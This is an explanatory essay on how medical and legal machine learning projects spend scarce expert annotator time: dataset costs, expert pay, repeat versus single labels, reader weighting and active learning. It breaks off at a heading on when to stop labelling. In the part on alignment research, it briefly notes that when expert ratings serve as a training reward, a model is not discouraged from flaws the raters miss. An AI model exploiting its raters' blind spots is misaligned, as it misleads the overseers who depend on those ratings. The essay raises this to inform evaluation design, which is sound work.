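# Budgeting scarce expert annotators: what medical and legal machine learning can teach alignment research

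## Why are expert labels scarce in medicine and law?

Many machine learning systems in medicine and law learn from examples paired with a person's answer. An ophthalmologist records the stage of disease shown in a photograph of a retina, or a lawyer marks the clause in a contract that stops one party from competing with the other. Each answer is a label, and the people who supply labels are annotators. Almost anyone can label pictures of cats and traffic lights, but labeling retinas and contracts requires years of training, and people with that training have other work to do. Both fields have had to decide how to use limited specialist time. Their choices are relevant to a newer shortage in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), where a few specialists rate research that AI systems produce.

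An expert label is a qualified specialist's judgement on one case, such as a diagnosis for an image or a category for a contract clause. The label budget is the money or expert time a project can spend on such judgements.

### Training, tuning and testing

That budget has to cover three uses. Most labels usually go to training, in which the model adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the experts'. Developers use a smaller set, called the tuning or validation set, to choose settings that training leaves open, such as the size of each adjustment or the number of passes through the data. They try several settings and keep whichever scores best on this set. The remaining labels are for testing the finished model. A case used in training or tuning can't provide a fair test, because the model may have memorised the answer or the developers may have picked settings that happened to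 suit that case.

Training can often absorb some wrong labels if there are enough right ones, but wrong labels do more harm in testing. If the experts' answers are wrong on 5% of the test cases, a model that gets every case right scores 95%, and you can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the experts were wrong. A test also needs enough of the rare cases. If a model catches 90% of the patients who have some disease, that figure has a standard error of 3 percentage points when measured on 100 such patients and 6 points when measured on 25. If one person in a hundred has the disease, a radiologist must read about 10,000 randomly drawn scans to find 100 patients who have it.

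### How labels become scores

Every score compares the answers of a model or a human reader with a reference standard, which is the set of answers treated as correct for scoring, even if some may be wrong. In medicine, the reference standard may be a biopsy or the later course of the illness, but often it is only what one or several specialists wrote about the image. Contract law has no equivalent of a biopsy, so a clause counts as an exclusivity clause when competent lawyers agree that it does.

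Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a tumour according to the reference standard. A model that flags 90 of those 100 and leaves 810 of the 900 healthy scans unflagged has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. But it also flags the other 90 healthy scans, so 90 of its 180 flags are wrong. Papers on legal text usually call sensitivity "recall" and pair it with precision, the share of flags that are right, which is only 50% here.

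Most models give each case a score instead of a yes or no, and moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity. The area under the curve that plots this trade-off, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn healthy one. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in three of the four diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

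Agreement coefficients compare readers with one another. If two radiologists each call 10 of the same 100 scans abnormal, but only 5 scans are on both lists, they agree on 90 scans. Most of those are scans that nearly everyone would call normal. Two readers who called 10% of scans abnormal at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the largest value that difference could have: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0.45 for these scans, makes a similar correction starting from disagreements, and it handles more than two readers, missing answers and graded scales. For both coefficients, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

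Neither coefficient measures truth. Two readers who learned from the same manual will share the manual's mistakes and agree beautifully about them.

### What one legal dataset cost

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, a set of 510 commercial contracts in which annotators marked 13,101 clauses under 41 headings, from governing law to uncapped liability. The Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts, spent a year on it. Most of the work is searching, since marked clauses make up about 10% of an average contract and any single heading accounts for about 0.25%.

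Law students did the first round of labelling. Each completed 70 to 100 hours of training, with videos by experienced attorneys, workshops, quizzes and practice contracts, and then followed a rulebook of more than 100 pages. They labelled contracts by hand in eBrevia, a contract review program, and ran keyword searches for clauses they had missed. They then exported the results one heading at a time, so that all the non-compete clauses, for example, appeared together, and highlighted the ones that looked wrong.

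Experienced attorneys then reviewed the reports, answered the students' questions and discussed doubtful clauses with them until they reached consensus, a simple form of adjudication. Next, eBrevia's AI tool listed "extras", clauses that it had assigned to a heading but that no person had marked. Attorneys and students added the correct ones and repeated the exercise until substantially all the remaining extras were wrong. Finally, volunteers did the clerical work of filling in yes/no answers for each contract in the exported file. This design used the attorneys mostly for checking and left much of the searching to students and software.

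Hendrycks and colleagues value the result at "over $2 million" and give their inputs, which makes the sum easy to redo:

- 9,283 pages × 4 reads = 37,132 page reads
- at 5 minutes a page, 3,094 hours; at 10 minutes, 6,189 hours
- at $500 an hour, $1.55 million to $3.09 million

The published figure of around $2 million for CUAD corresponds to about six and a half minutes a page, or roughly $150 for each marked clause. Hendrycks and colleagues call it conservative, though their own inputs allow a lower figure. *LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) also puts the cost of replicating CUAD at around $2 million, but it uses the same pages, minutes and hourly rate, so its estimate adds no independent support.

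The weak point of the estimate is its rate of $500 an hour. That is the low end of what large US law firms typically bill, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at $500 to $900. The client pays this rate to the firm, and it has to cover much more than the lawyer's wage. Brown (2026), in *My first law firm billed clients $600 per hour*, complains about this gap, since the work her firm billed at that rate was data entry. Law students, who do not bill at $500, also did much of the reading in CUAD. But the estimate also omits work that would raise the total. Each student needed 70 to 100 hours of training before labelling anything that counted, and an attorney had to write the labelling rules.

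Hendrycks and colleagues used 80% of the contracts for training and 20%, about 102 contracts, for testing. In preliminary experiments, they set aside a small validation set to choose the learning rate and the number of training passes. By the arithmetic above, labelling the test contracts alone would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the assumed rate. Even so, the test set was small enough that the random split left it without any price restriction clauses, so the scoring excluded that heading.

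More training labels helped. With ten times as many training contracts, the area under the precision-recall curve (a metric similar to AUC that suits rare targets) rose from 27.6% to 42.6% for RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019. Further pretraining on about 8 gigabytes of unlabelled contracts added less than 3 points. Current models start with far more general knowledge of contracts, so they probably would not gain the same amount from extra labels, but evaluating them still requires a trustworthy test set.

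### What doctors and lawyers earn for labelling now

The market for expert AI training work has since become better evidence of price than law firm billing. Companies such as Mercor and Scale AI's platform Outlier recruit professionals to write hard cases and grade AI models' answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), a listing for similar work, gives a range of $140 to $400 and requires an active US bar licence. Ordinary rates are lower. Mercor's advertisements, collected in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, offer lawyers $60 to $150 an hour and doctors $110 to $250, with an average of $111 across all of the company's experts.

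Pay can vary widely even within one specialty, such as radiology. Outlier's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026), a January listing on a radiology society's job board, offers up to $120 an hour. Ben's Bites, a newsletter summarising a Financial Times profile of Mercor, gives up to $375. If three radiologists each read the same 1,000 chest X-rays, at two minutes per read, the work would take 100 hours and cost $12,000 at the lower rate or $37,500 at the higher one.

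Experts may also receive less than the advertised pay. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale University, who notes that a better credential raises the advertised rate but the platform still controls payment and conditions. The article also describes a Texas lawsuit alleging that Mercor deducted hours before paying its experts.

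These hourly rates change the CUAD total. Each row below uses a different rate but the same pages, minutes and four reads.

| Hourly rate | 5 minutes a page | 10 minutes a page |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (bottom of Mercor's range for lawyers) | $0.19 million | $0.37 million |
| $150 (top of Mercor's range for lawyers) | $0.46 million | $0.93 million |
| $500 (the rate assumed for CUAD) | $1.55 million | $3.09 million |
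| $900 (top of the law firm billing range) | $2.78 million | $5.57 million |

Reading speed changes the total by a factor of two and the hourly rate by a factor of fifteen, so the $2 million figure for expert labels mostly reflects an assumption about whom one hires and through whom. The table also assumes that the $60 lawyer produces the same labels as the $900 one, which is doubtful. The buyer even runs some risk of not getting a lawyer's judgement at all. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

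### A high price, or too few people

People call expert labels scarce when there are enough qualified specialists but they charge a lot, and also when only a limited number of people can make the judgement. A larger budget buys more labels in the first case, but in the second it mainly moves the experts from one employer to another.

For doctors and lawyers in general, the evidence leans towards price as the reason labels are scarce. In January 2026, Mercor claimed on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day (Fortune, 2026). Later figures in Dagens PS are $111 an hour and more than $4 million a day. Dividing daily payments by the hourly rate gives about 23,000 paid hours a day at first and about 36,000 later. The average rate rose by some 30% and the hours by more than half, so higher pay was still attracting people. This evidence is rough because the numbers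 are the company's own and the mix of professions may have changed in between.

Dagens PS reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what the company can supply. Foody sells access to experts, so he has an interest in their seeming rare. If his figure is right, it might point to a shortage of people, but demand can also exceed supply simply because the current rate is too low.

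The narrower the required qualification, the more the number of qualified people limits the work. If only 20 people can judge a certain kind of case and each can spare five hours a week, they have 100 hours a week between them, and a job the size of CUAD's reading would take 31 to 62 weeks whatever the pay. Training more specialists takes years. CUAD avoided this limit because attorneys could write their knowledge down as rules and teach it to students in 70 to 100 hours. The students became proxy labelers, cheaper people whose labels stand in for the specialist's. This worked for finding clauses, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished from a higher level of contract work that they left out of the dataset. At that level, experienced lawyers use their knowledge of a client to advise it on what a clause means for its business, and nobody has a 100-page rulebook for doing so.

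Open-ended judgement is also slow. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer advanced science questions, and that each question took about two hours. Each answer therefore cost about $200, not including the cost of checking it.

Alignment research seems to face the harder version of each of these conditions. Few people can tell sound alignment research from research that is only plausible, so the number of experts is probably a tighter limit than their fees. Their work is closer to the senior lawyer's advice than to the student's clause-marking, and each rating may require reading a whole study. The ratings may also serve as a training reward, the score that a model learns to raise, and training would then not discourage flaws that the raters regularly miss. The same few people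 would have to supply the labels that test the model afterwards, and there may be no independent check, such as a biopsy, to show whether they were right.

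## Should a fixed budget buy more cases or more opinions on each case?

The $2 million estimate for CUAD was based on four reads of every page. The same money would have paid for one read each of four times as many contracts, and most labelling projects face a similar choice. Suppose a hospital can afford 300 readings of chest scans, and its readers are right 80% of the time about whether a scan shows a tumour. It can buy one reading for each of 300 scans and get 300 labels at 80% accuracy, or buy three readings for each of 100 scans, take the majority vote, and get 100 labels at 89.6% accuracy. Redundancy is the number of independent opinions on each case, so the hospital is choosing between a redundancy of one and a redundancy of three.

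### What extra opinions add

The majority is right when all three readers are right or when exactly two are. If the readers make their mistakes independently, the chances are:

- all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384 (three times, because any one of them may be the reader who is wrong)
- majority right: 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula, which adds up the chances of every outcome in which only a minority of readers are wrong. It produces the following figures.

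| One reader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

When each reader is 90% accurate, a majority vote of three removes most of the errors, so a fourth and fifth reader add little. Even five readers leave almost a third of the labels wrong if each is only 60% accurate. Voting is also poor value when one reader is much better than the others. Readers who are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate reach 90.2% together, which is barely better than using the best reader alone and takes three times as many readings.

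All of this assumes that readers make independent mistakes, but real readers share some of theirs. A faint tumour behind a rib, for example, is hard for everybody. Suppose every reader misreads the same 10% of scans, and each is independently right 88.9% of the time on the rest. Each reader is still right on 80% of all scans, but the majority of three is now right on 96.6% of the ordinary scans and none of the hard ones, or 86.9% overall. Even with 50 readers, the hospital could not get above 90%. If the readers share every mistake, the second and third opinions add nothing.

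Returns from extra labels also fall quickly with real annotators. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used recorded conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and measured how well the other labels predicted it. In IEMOCAP, one of their three collections, the first label multiplied the probability given to the hidden label by about 1.8 on average, and the second multiplied it by a further 1.25. Across the collections, the second label improved the prediction 32% to 38% as much as the first, on the logarithmic scale they used. Emotion labels often have no correct answer, so these results only measure how well people's labels predict one another.

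Wen and colleagues also compared spreading a budget evenly over utterances with buying three labels for some and none for the rest. Spreading the budget evenly did better in all 15 comparisons. However, the task was to forecast how the annotators would label the next utterance, so the result is only indirect evidence about training a classifier.

### Labels for training

For training, it is usually better to buy one opinion on each of many cases, as long as the annotators are fairly accurate and extra cases cost little. A model combines what it learns from similar cases, so one opinion on a new tumour scan partly substitutes for a second opinion on an old one.

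*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tests this most directly. It used a budget of 12,000 labels to train three language models on four tasks, such as spotting offensive posts and answering questions about news articles. Labelling 12,000 cases once beat labelling 4,000 cases three times for every model on every task, though the margins were modest. Averaged over the models, the score was 81.5 against 80.4 for offensive posts, and 58.7 against 56.9 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the best available labels for all 12,000 cases gave 82.0 and 59.6, so noise in the single labels lowered these scores by less than a point. The better labels from labelling each case three times did not make up for having two thirds fewer cases. These were tasks for crowd workers, however, and a specialist's mistakes may do more harm.

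*Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives an upper bound on the extra error that a model picks up from noisy labels. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is proportional to √r / (1 − 2β), where r is the number of readings per case and β is the average probability still assigned to the wrong answer after those readings. More readings per case reduce β but raise √r, because the same budget covers fewer cases. The bound is lowest with one reading per case when readers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

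The hospital's readers, at 80%, fall just short of that. With one reading, β is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the expression comes to 2.78. With three readings, β falls to about 0.17 and the expression to 2.62, so three readings are slightly better. With readers at 85%, the figures are 2.04 for one reading and 2.19 for three, so one reading is better. I would not base a budget on differences this small, because the comparison is between limits on the error, and the actual errors may be ordered differently.

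The proof of the threshold also assumes yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, readers of identical skill, and a particular training method. That method first trains a model on the raw labels, then checks each reader against the model's predictions. Readers who often disagree with the model get less weight when it is retrained. This only works if each reader labels enough cases for a pattern of disagreement to show.

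In experiments with this method, Khetan and colleagues found single labels best even when annotators were much less reliable. In one simulation with ten image categories, only about one worker in five was reliable and the rest guessed. The same held for real crowd labels of everyday objects in photographs. But when they weighted the simulated workers in a more conventional way, the model improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. A project that trains in the ordinary way should therefore be more willing to buy repeat labels.

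Repeat labels are easiest to justify when labels are very noisy. Sheng and colleagues took 12 standard datasets, flipped some of the correct labels at random, and trained decision trees on the result. On a mushroom dataset, they compared adding labels to a fixed set of cases with labelling new ones. Repeats worked better at 60% label accuracy with 100 cases in hand, while new cases worked better at 80% with 50 cases. Accuracy as low as 60% may be realistic for some specialists, since the paper cites a survey of five experts in which no two agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, also found that repeats became more useful as labels got noisier, using poker hands and handwritten digits to which they had added errors.

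Repeated labels are also more worthwhile when cases cost money. If obtaining a scan costs three times as much as reading it, a scan with one reading costs 4 units and a scan with five readings costs 8. Getting five readings per scan instead of one then halves the number of scans the budget covers, whereas if scans were free it would cut the number by four fifths. With this price ratio and 60% accuracy, Sheng and colleagues found that five labels per case beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Medical scans are often expensive to obtain because someone has to get permission to use each one and remove the patient's details. For a rare disease, more scans may not be available at all.

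A project can also label most cases once and buy extra labels only for the doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 cases once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 cases that the model found hardest to fit, again using 12,000 labels in total. This design averaged 81.6 and 59.1 on the two tasks above, which was clearly better than the three-label design but only slightly better than single labelling. On offensive posts, it made the largest of the three models slightly worse.

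Sheng and colleagues found that buying more labels for the cases whose existing labels were most evenly split did worse in the long run than taking cases in turn. If readers are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the answer, but under this rule the case still counts as badly split and keeps getting more labels. Meanwhile, a case on which three readers happened to make the same mistake never gets another label. A better rule combined the uncertainty left by the votes with the uncertainty of a model trained on the other cases. At 60% label accuracy, it raised the trained model's average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

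*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) gives every case, labeled or not, a confidence score that averages the model's prediction with any labels people have already given. The case with the lowest score gets the next label. If a case has only one label and the model confidently predicts a different one, that case is likely to get a second opinion. If the model and all the readers confidently agree on every case labeled so far, the next labels go to new cases.

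A small team may have only one expert annotator. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, set aside 20% of the budget for rechecking suspicious labels, with the same annotator if necessary. They argue that asking one expert again is mathematically equivalent to asking several experts with the same average error rate. That holds if the expert's errors are independent each time. A tired radiologist may well catch a slip on a second look, but one who has learned the wrong sign for a disease will probably repeat the mistake.

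### Labels for testing

How best to spend a test set's annotation budget depends on whether the goal is to learn which of two models is better or how good one model is.

Single labels are also better for choosing between two models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best use of a budget of noisy labels for this purpose is to collect one label for each of as many cases as possible. Suppose the hospital uses its 300 readings to compare model A, which is right on 90% of scans, with model B, which is right on 85%, and the models disagree on 15% of scans. Only the disagreements affect the comparison, and A is right on two thirds of them. A single reading at 80% accuracy agrees with A on 60% of the disagreements, and a majority of three agrees with A on 63%. Reading 300 scans once each covers about 45 disagreements, while reading 100 scans three times each covers only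 about 15. The chance that the labels favour A overall is about 91% with the 45 single readings and 85% with the 15 majority votes.

The example assumes that label errors are unrelated to the models' errors. If B learned from the same readers who label the test, it may repeat their mistakes, and the test will then count those mistakes as correct. More single labels from those readers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

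A test set for measuring one model's accuracy needs more opinions per case. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 95% of the time scores only 77% when judged against single readings that are 80% accurate, and about 86% against majority votes of three such readings. Adding more scans with one reading each makes the 77% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 95%.

A cheaper fix is to buy second readings on part of the test set and use them to estimate how often readers are wrong. Two independent readers who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of yes-or-no cases, so an agreement rate of 68% implies 80% accuracy, and the hospital can then correct the model's score from 77% to 95%. Shared mistakes bias this estimate too, because they raise agreement and make the readers look more accurate than they are. The correction also applies only to the average score and doesn't show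 which labels are wrong. Anyone who wants to study a model's individual mistakes or publish a reference standard needs a reliable label for each case, which usually requires several opinions and often some discussion among the readers.

### Giving better readers more weight

A majority vote treats every reader alike. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each reader's reliability without knowing the right answers, and most later methods build on it. The procedure, as Khetan and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

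1. Take the majority vote on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare every reader with the provisional answers, and record how often that reader gives each label when the answer is, say, "tumour" or "healthy".
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to readers with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Weighting readers by their accuracy can overturn a majority vote. Suppose a reader who is right 90% of the time says "tumour", two readers who are right 60% of the time say "healthy", and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The first reader's answer makes "tumour" 9 times as likely as "healthy" (0.9 / 0.1). Each of the others favours "healthy" by 1.5 to 1 (0.6 / 0.4), or 2.25 to 1 together. Since 9 / 2.25 = 4, the odds are 4 to 1 for a tumour, a probability of 80%.

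Keeping separate records for each answer matters in medicine because many readers err mostly in one direction. A cautious radiologist might flag 95% of tumours but also 30% of healthy scans. A verdict of "tumour" from this reader raises the odds of a tumour only about threefold (0.95 / 0.30), while a verdict of "healthy" lowers them by a factor of 14 (0.70 / 0.05).

This weighting often improves only slightly on a plain vote. Projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per case, which is little evidence of how accurate each reader is. With about nine labels on each photograph of everyday objects, Khetan and colleagues found that the weighting raised a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.433 to 0.447. Training on the dataset's final, corrected labels gave 0.512. With only one label per case, the procedure fails because each reader agrees perfectly with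 the provisional answers and so appears to make no errors.

The method treats agreement with other readers as a sign of skill, so if most readers share a mistake, it rates the one who avoids it as less skilled and gives that reader less weight.

### Asking again only when in doubt

Screening programmes need an answer for each patient as the scans come in, and some scans are much easier than others. In *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025) therefore vary the number of readers from case to case. Their program estimates each reader's accuracy with a trust value of (s + 1) / (t + 2), where t is the number of cases the reader has labelled and s is the estimated number labelled correctly. A new reader starts at 50%, and a reader with 16 of 18 right has 85%.

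Two readers label every new case, and the program combines their answers and trust values into a confidence level. If the confidence reaches a threshold set in advance, the case is finished. Otherwise, more readers label it, one at a time, until the confidence is high enough or no readers are left. After each case, the program updates the trust values using the same kind of estimation that Dawid and Skene used.

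If a yes-or-no question has a confidence threshold of 95% and every reader has a trust value of 85%, the chance that the first two readers are both right is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. If they agree, the confidence is 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or 97%, and the case is finished. If they disagree, the confidence is 50% and a third reader is needed. The third opinion raises it to 85%, still too low, so a fourth reader is added. If the vote is then three to one, the confidence is 97% again.

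With equal readers, then, the rule amounts to stopping when one answer leads by two votes. If the trust values are accurate and there are enough readers, this takes an average of 2.7 readings per case and gives the right answer 97.0% of the time. Five readings for every case would give 97.3%, so the flexible rule is nearly as accurate with just over half as many readings.

Bary and colleagues report that using a confidence threshold to decide how many opinions to collect on each case saves up to 50% compared with asking a fixed number of readers. In the clearest example, 110 crowd workers had sorted 291 tweets about the weather into four classes. Reaching 88% accuracy took 12 opinions per tweet with a fixed number and 6 on average with the threshold. The study also tested 700 music clips labelled by 44 crowd workers, and 34,406 image patches of brain tumours. The tumour labels came from six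 neural networks instead of pathologists, so none of the labels in the study came from clinicians. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) also used a confidence threshold, with simulated labellers, and reports labelling roughly 23% or 50% more cases for the same money, depending on the conditions.

The study assigns the same price to every reading and sets no limit on each reader's workload. On the tumour images, the best results came from always asking the most trusted readers first, which left a few of them doing most of the work. In a hospital, those readers would probably be the senior specialists with the least time to spare. If they also charged more than their colleagues, the cost calculations would change.

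Assuming independent errors is riskier here than in a fixed design, because the program stops collecting opinions when the first readers agree. Suppose again that every reader misreads the same 10% of scans, while each is still right 85% of the time overall. When the first two readers agree, the program reports 97% confidence, but they are right only 89% of the time. They always agree on the scans that everyone misreads, so the third reader never sees those scans. The trust values don't reveal the problem either, since they too depend on how well the readers agree with one another.

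## Which cases should the specialist read, and when can the reading stop?

Bary and colleagues varied the number of readers per scan but took the scans in the order they arrived. A hospital with 50,000 stored scans and money for 2,000 labels also has to decide which 2,000 its radiologists should read. If it draws them at random, most will probably show healthy patients and look much alike, so the radiologists will spend hours labelling scans that the model already classifies correctly. In active learning, the model chooses which unlabelled cases a person labels next, aiming to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

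### How the model chooses

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Specialists label a first batch of cases, often drawn at random.
2. The team trains a model on that batch.
3. The model scores every case in the unlabelled pool, giving a probability for each possible answer.
4. A selection rule ranks the pool by those scores, and the specialists label the cases at the top, perhaps 20 of them.
5. The team retrains the model on all the labels so far and goes back to step 3.

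Many selection rules pick the cases on which the model is least certain. With two possible answers, these are the cases closest to 50%. With more answers, different measures of uncertainty can pick different cases. Suppose a model that sorts skin lesions into three types gives lesion A probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%, and lesion B 40%, 30% and 30%. Margin sampling picks the case with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities, which is A (2 percentage points, against 10 for B). Entropy sampling picks the case whose probabilities are most evenly spread, which is B (1.57 bits, against 1.12 for A).

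Choosing cases by uncertainty alone tends to produce repetitive batches. If the model is uncertain about one blurry frame of an ultrasound video, it will also be uncertain about the frames on either side, and the specialist ends up labelling nearly the same picture 20 times. Other rules therefore select for variety. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. A program clusters the images by their embeddings, and the specialist labels one image from each cluster. Many methods combine uncertainty with variety.

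### The cold start

The first model has learned from very few labels, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases to label next. This is known as the cold start problem. If the first 20 scans include no cysts, the model may confidently call every cyst healthy, and a rule based on uncertainty will skip them all. No trained model exists before the first batch is labeled, so most methods for choosing that batch rely on variety, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *MedCAL-Bench*.

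One study tested seven ways of choosing a first batch, each with embeddings from 14 pretrained models, on seven medical image datasets. Most combinations of method and model beat random choice on most datasets. But random choice was competitive on every dataset and always beat some of the methods, and the results depended heavily on which pretrained model supplied the embeddings. Six of the seven methods could beat random choice on every dataset with the right pretrained model, but a hospital starting a new project doesn't know which model that is.

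Choosing the first batch well can improve results slightly. In *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026), Levy, Assayag and colleagues clustered the images automatically and drew from each cluster in proportion to its size. Compared with random choice, this raised the Dice score, which measures how closely the area a model outlines matches an expert's outline (1 is an exact match), from 0.918 to 0.929 on one chest X-ray dataset and from 0.928 to 0.950 on another. In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025), a varied first batch also gave a notable early advantage across ten language tasks, but no single selection rule was best on all of them.

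### Does it beat random choice?

*How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) compared eight selection strategies with random choice on four medical image tasks and estimated how many labels each strategy would need to reach a target accuracy. In the table, "Recommended" means the strategy that the paper's planning tool picked for the task.

| Task | Recommended | Random choice | Costliest strategy |
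|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | 435 | 684 | 2,418 |
| Brain tumour MRI | 895 | 1,800 | 3,099 |
| Skin lesions | 1,715 | 4,151 | 4,886 |
| Breast ultrasound | 209 | 265 | 316 |

The headline saving of up to 82% compares the recommended strategy with the least efficient one. Compared with random choice, the savings are 21% to 59%, which is still a lot of radiologist time. But on every task, at least two of the eight strategies did worse than random choice, so a team that picks an active learning method off the shelf could easily use more radiologist time than if it had chosen cases at random.

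Random choice also looks stronger when it uses a little knowledge of the task. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained over 7,500 models to outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, using labels for small blocks of each scan. All five active learning methods beat choosing blocks purely at random. But most of a scan is background, and many random blocks contain nothing else. So the team also tried centring two thirds of the random blocks on a randomly chosen structure or its edge. No active learning method reliably beat this version, and only one won slightly more often than it lost. Someone has to find the organ first, but this takes much less time than tracing it, as with a kidney.

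The reasons differed between datasets. On abdominal scans with 15 organs, the active methods kept selecting the same few organs, and the resulting models sometimes missed small ones such as the adrenal glands altogether. Aimed random choice avoided this by picking every organ equally often. On kidney scans, active learning did better because it picked the confusing background areas. Aimed random choice included too little background, so the resulting model marked kidneys and tumours where there were none.

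With few labels, the methods that took the most uncertain blocks were among the worst, because the blocks were so alike. Adding some randomness to the ranking helped early on, but less so later. Smaller batches with more retraining also helped, though in a real project the specialist would have to come back more often.

In a follow-up, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), Lüth, Traub and colleagues repaired both weaknesses. Their new method spreads two thirds of its choices evenly over the structures that the model predicts. It also adds random noise to the ranking, with strong noise in early rounds and less in later ones. It was the only method that generally beat aimed random choice across 24 settings, and it continued to perform well on four new datasets with its configuration fixed in advance. Much of the improvement seems to come from balance and variety, the same qualities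 that made random choice hard to beat.

A hospital can't easily check which strategy suits its own data. To compare five strategies properly, it would have to let each one choose its own cases and pay for five sets of labels, which would use up the labels a good strategy is meant to save. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. Machnio and colleagues propose avoiding it by having each strategy reorder the same small pilot set. In their experiments, though, each strategy appears to have chosen from the whole pool, and the pilot covered up to 30% of the full run. For fetal ultrasound that would be about 2,100 labels, nearly five times the 435 that the recommended strategy was supposed to need.

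### Fewer labels is not the same as less time

*Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving in radiologists' work rather than in labels. The program generates synthetic ultrasound images near the limits of what the current model can classify, finds the real unlabelled images that most resemble them, and sends only the real ones to be labelled. Models trained on these images had a higher AUC than models trained on random ones in all 24 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 10.

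The paper estimates that this cuts annotation workload by 24% to 84%, but nobody timed radiologists working through the two kinds of selection. Six radiologists diagnosed sets of ultrasound images, which gave a reading time per correct label. Duan and colleagues then multiplied that time by the number of labels each strategy needed to reach the same model performance. Because the same reading time applies to both strategies, it cancels out, and the percentages depend only on the label counts.

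If the chosen images are harder than average, the estimated saving is too high. Suppose random choice needs 1,000 images at 30 seconds each, and active learning needs 760, a saving of 24%. If each chosen image takes 40 seconds, the radiologist spends 507 minutes on the 760, compared with 500 on the random 1,000. An 84% saving would disappear only if each chosen image took more than six times as long as a random one. Duan and colleagues defend assuming equal times because every image gets a single diagnosis. That assumption is more plausible for a one-word answer than for outlining, where a block full of organs takes far longer than a block of background.

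The study also shows how uncertainty sampling can fail on a rare condition. In a set of carotid artery images, 18% were abnormal. With 10% of the labels, entropy sampling produced the second most accurate model, but that model caught only 17.7% of the abnormal cases, fewer than the 19.2% caught by the model trained on a random sample. The model trained with the new method caught 41.5% but raised more false alarms.

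Few studies have measured specialists' time directly. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews several in which people corrected a model's outlines while it kept learning. In one, two annotators spent equal time correcting a model's outlines and drawing full outlines by hand. Models trained on the corrections gave measurements that matched the reference slightly better (an R² of 0.80 against 0.75), but the difference was not significant. In another, a physician outlined 933 hearts with a model's help, and the last ten took 122 seconds each on average, against 421 by hand. The physician saved time by having a draft to correct, which may help more than choosing cases cleverly.

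Most active learning tests also assume that the annotator is always right. The radiologists in the ultrasound study were correct about 70% of the time overall and less than 40% of the time on ovaries. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods with labels from crowd workers, who were correct 57% to 79% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. No method was consistently best, and on news articles even the best were not significantly better than random choice. Methods that used labels from several people for the same text tended to do better than methods that tried to pick the single best annotator, which fits the earlier finding that repeat labels help more when labels are noisy.

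### When to stop labelling for training

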